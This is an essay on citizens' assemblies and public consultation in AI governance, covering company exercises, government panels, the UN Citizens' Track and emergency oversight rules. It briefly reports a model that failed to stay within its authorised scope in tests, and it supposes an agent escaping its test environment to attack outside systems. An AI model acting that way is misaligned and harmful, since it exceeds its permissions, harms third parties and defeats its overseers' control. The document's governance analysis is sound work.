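Anthropic's exercise, Collective Constitutional AI, had the most direct link to a model. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked participants to propose principles and vote on one another's. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own, and trained a small model on each constitution. The model trained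 on the public's principles showed less bias on a standard test than the one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well in language and mathematics.

Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model. One experiment with a small model is limited support for that, but it suggests that using the public's principles need not make a model less capable. The participants voted without discussing the principles, so the exercise was closer to a survey than an assembly.

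Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But Landemore reports that a small internal team wrote the new January 2026 constitution, with input from the model and a few outside experts but none from the public.

OpenAI gave each of its ten teams $100,000 to test a method. Landemore says the programme fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. That criticism of its scale is fair, but in 2025 OpenAI did ask about 1,000 people how its models should behave and changed some of its published rules in response.

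Meta has repeated its exercises more than the others. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes the 2023 forum on generative AI, which Meta ran with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. According to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, participants in Meta's forums were open to many uses of chatbots as long as companies kept them properly informed. A Meta official told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment to using such input was "very real", though it was still working out how.

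In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in a joint forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* says that academics and civil society groups checked the briefing papers. The public participants favoured agents for low-risk, repetitive tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, but became more open to these if the user had to approve the final step. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms, which Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) contrasts with guessing from a person's location or language.

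Cohere's chief AI officer responded that the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities of security, privacy and safeguards. A company can easily agree with results that support its existing priorities. A recommendation that delayed a product or reduced revenue would be a harder test of its commitment. In its account, Meta does not name any product that any of the companies changed.

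### Government panels and consultations

In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU, 60 randomly selected Belgians met for three weekends to discuss how the EU should deal with AI, then gave their conclusions to the government. EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to influence its main rules and could at most affect how governments applied them.

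Local governments have tried smaller exercises. According to *Reimagining Democratic Engagement*, Washington, D.C., was the first American city to use the online platform Deliberation.io, which it used for a public listening session on AI. A city can learn from a listening session what worries people, but not how common each worry is unless the participants resemble the population. *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) describes a plan for about 65 Brussels residents to discuss digital technology in autumn 2026, as members of the region's fourth climate assembly, and make recommendations to the regional government.

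The European Citizens' Panel that reported in November 2026 was larger, but AI was only one of about ten topics. Its 150 members discussed how to make democracy more resilient. They met in Brussels in September, online in October and in Brussels again in November, when they voted on their recommendations. According to Missions Publiques' *European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience*, a committee of experts supported them throughout.

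Portfolio's *Brüsszel a demokrácia védelméről kérdezett, az európaiak az üres lakásokat is megadóztatnák* (2026) reports that the organisers reserved a third of the seats for people aged 16 to 29. The votes therefore cannot show how Europeans as a whole would have voted. The members interpreted the question they were given broadly. They argued that people struggling to keep their homes have little energy for public life, and suggested taxing empty housing. They also wanted governments to pay social benefits automatically where possible. When a majority refused to list irregular migration among the threats to democracy, a footnote recorded the disagreement.

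Few people responded to the three government requests for comments on AI examined in *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025). Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, or roughly one for every 50,000 Australians, one million Americans and 700,000 Colombians. Individuals sent 74 percent of the American responses and 36 percent of the publicly available Australian ones, while academics sent more than half of the Colombian ones.

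None of the three governments advertised its request widely, and Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials responded to what people told them. Choosing a panel by lot would have solved the publicity problem, but it would not have made officials respond.

### The Citizens' Track

In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. A coalition called the Citizens' Track used the occasion to propose a permanent place for the public in such meetings. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) reports that the coalition published a white paper on the opening day.

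In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies proposes that communities hold their own assemblies on AI and that international bodies commit to hearing from the public. "Docking points" would connect the two by giving negotiators a set time and place to consider the assemblies' conclusions. Davies asks governments to create the docking points and funders to pay for the local assemblies and the organisation that would connect them.

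Local assemblies could hear from people whom a single global panel would miss, but their reports are hard to combine. Suppose 200 communities send reports, half of them from countries with well-funded civic groups. Someone has to decide whether each report counts equally, whether to adjust for population, and what to do when two reports conflict. The institution that formally receives the reports should also have to reply to them.

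So far the coalition has had access to the UN process but no formal power in it. It organised sessions on a "Multistakeholder Day" around the Dialogue, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE lists "multistakeholder engagement" among the themes of the official summary, but that phrase usually refers to inviting organisations with an interest in the subject, not to responding to a citizens' assembly. The coalition sent recommendations for the next Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, and held workshops in September on a toolkit for community assemblies (Citizens' Track on AI).

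### Who set the pace in 2026

The most consequential decisions about AI in 2026 were about how fast to proceed. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* that it paused part of its training for two weeks that summer. In September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 29 September, according to the Associated Press, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditing.

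No citizens' panel appears in these accounts. OpenAI made the first two decisions itself. An elected president took part in the third, which gives it some democratic backing, but the accord is not legally enforceable.

A similar group drew up principles in Britain. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that the Ditchley Foundation published ten of them in late 2026. They grew out of a meeting the king had convened with AI companies, and the foundation unveiled them at a second meeting. One is that humans must always be in control of the technology. Most panels would probably agree, but the principle is too broad to settle how much speed or profit a company should give up to keep that control.

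In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argue that a citizens' assembly could help slow the frontier AI race. They compare the race to a "stag hunt", a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but each player will cooperate only if they trust the others to do the same.

Suppose two companies each get 4 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A company that thinks its rival will slow down with probability p expects 4p from slowing down and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing. Slowing down is better when p is above 2/3, so credible assurance that the rival will slow down can be enough to end the race.

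Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators continuing access to their systems. Landemore and Tang reply that evaluators cannot reassure a rival government if the companies engage them and they use the companies' risk thresholds. They want a witness that every side trusts, which might be an assembly independent of both companies and governments.

But the argument depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 5 points instead of 3, each company would do better by racing no matter what its rival did. Assurance would not help, and the companies would need penalties for breaking an agreement. An assembly also cannot inspect a data centre, so it would depend on technical evaluators for its facts. It might contribute most by setting the thresholds those evaluators apply, but the US and Chinese governments would still have to accept those thresholds.

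### Advice as a first step

DemNext makes three criticisms of company exercises: the companies choose the questions, the results do not bind them, and the methods often fall short of established standards, for example by screening out people who know nothing about AI. The first seems the most serious, because the exercises in the table concerned how products should behave or how to consult people. A participant who thought a company should not build the next model had no obvious way to get that view into the results, so a company can follow every recommendation from such a panel and still keep control of the decisions that matter most.

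Kris Rose, who worked on Meta's forums, defends them as a beginning in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026). He wants the public to set values and priorities, and experts to work out how to put them into practice. This division is sensible, although experts' technical choices will also involve values. Rose also cites a rise in Taiwanese citizens' trust from 9 percent in 2014 to 70 percent in 2020, which Tang credits to new forms of governance. These figures are weak evidence of what deliberation contributed, because Taiwan also changed its governing party in 2016 and handled the first year of Covid-19 unusually well.

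There is a better case for having public panels give advice. Companies already make these decisions without public input, so a panel's report at least gives outsiders something to compare those decisions with. Opinion polls are a poor substitute because, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, they give only broad indications of how people judge competing proposals. Organisers have also learned how to run deliberations online in several countries at once, and a future regulator could use that experience.

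Advice may or may not lead to anything stronger. Anthropic held a public exercise in 2023 but wrote its 2026 constitution without one, which is a step in the wrong direction. A company could make its commitment easier to check by promising beforehand to publish a reply to each recommendation, and by letting an independent body choose the question and appoint the organisers.

Outside pressure would also help get a panel's recommendations adopted. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on temporary panels and should pay more attention to lasting publics. A union or a patients' group can still campaign for a panel's recommendation two years after the panel has disbanded.

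### Acting in time

Assemblies are too slow for some decisions about AI, but not all. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI in November 2027. Ireland's assembly and France's convention each did their main work in less than a year, so governments could still hold an assembly before that summit if they started soon.

If an AI agent breaks out of its test environment and starts attacking other companies' computers, engineers have to find out what happened and stop it within hours. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are badly suited to diagnosing such an emergency because they lack the time and specialist knowledge, and because sharing the technical details could be dangerous. It proposes that they instead decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do, and review afterwards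 whether officials kept to those limits.

For example, an assembly could recommend that a regulator have the power to halt training for 14 days when an agent attacks an outside system, that a court approve any extension, and that the company publish a report within two months. Engineers and the regulator would then decide whether an attack had happened and how to contain it. The regulator needs its own specialists and a legal right to inspect, because the company's experts may know the system best, but their employer loses money when training stops.

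Because time is short, Landemore proposes consulting the public in three tiers. Within months, AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should and should never do. Live online deliberation would then improve the resulting draft, and citizens' assemblies, ending with a global one, could later confirm or replace it. The first tier could be fast, since in 2025 Anthropic's AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week.

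But those were users of one product who agreed to an interview, and they did not deliberate together. A billion answers collected this way would still leave out people who do not use chatbots, including some who object to them. Landemore also cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found AI models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared. A model that summarised the world's answers could skew the summary towards its own values. The first draft would therefore be useful as a list of questions for an assembly, but governments should not treat it as humanity's judgement.

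A standing panel could respond faster than a new assembly because its members would already know the subject. Suppose a country selects 60 people by lot for one-year terms and replaces 20 of them every four months. Right after each change, 40 members would still have at least four months' experience. The panel could review the emergency rules twice a year and meet within days when a company proposed something the rules did not cover. The European Commission regularly uses its panels in EU policymaking, but it recruits new members for each subject, so they start without that experience.

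Members who gain experience by spending a year with AI specialists may also come to think like them, and companies would know whom to lobby. Short terms, a public record of every meeting with a company and a ban on taking industry jobs for a few years after leaving the panel would reduce both risks. The panel would still need the regulator to give it confidential test results, because otherwise it would be judging AI companies on the evidence they chose to publish.
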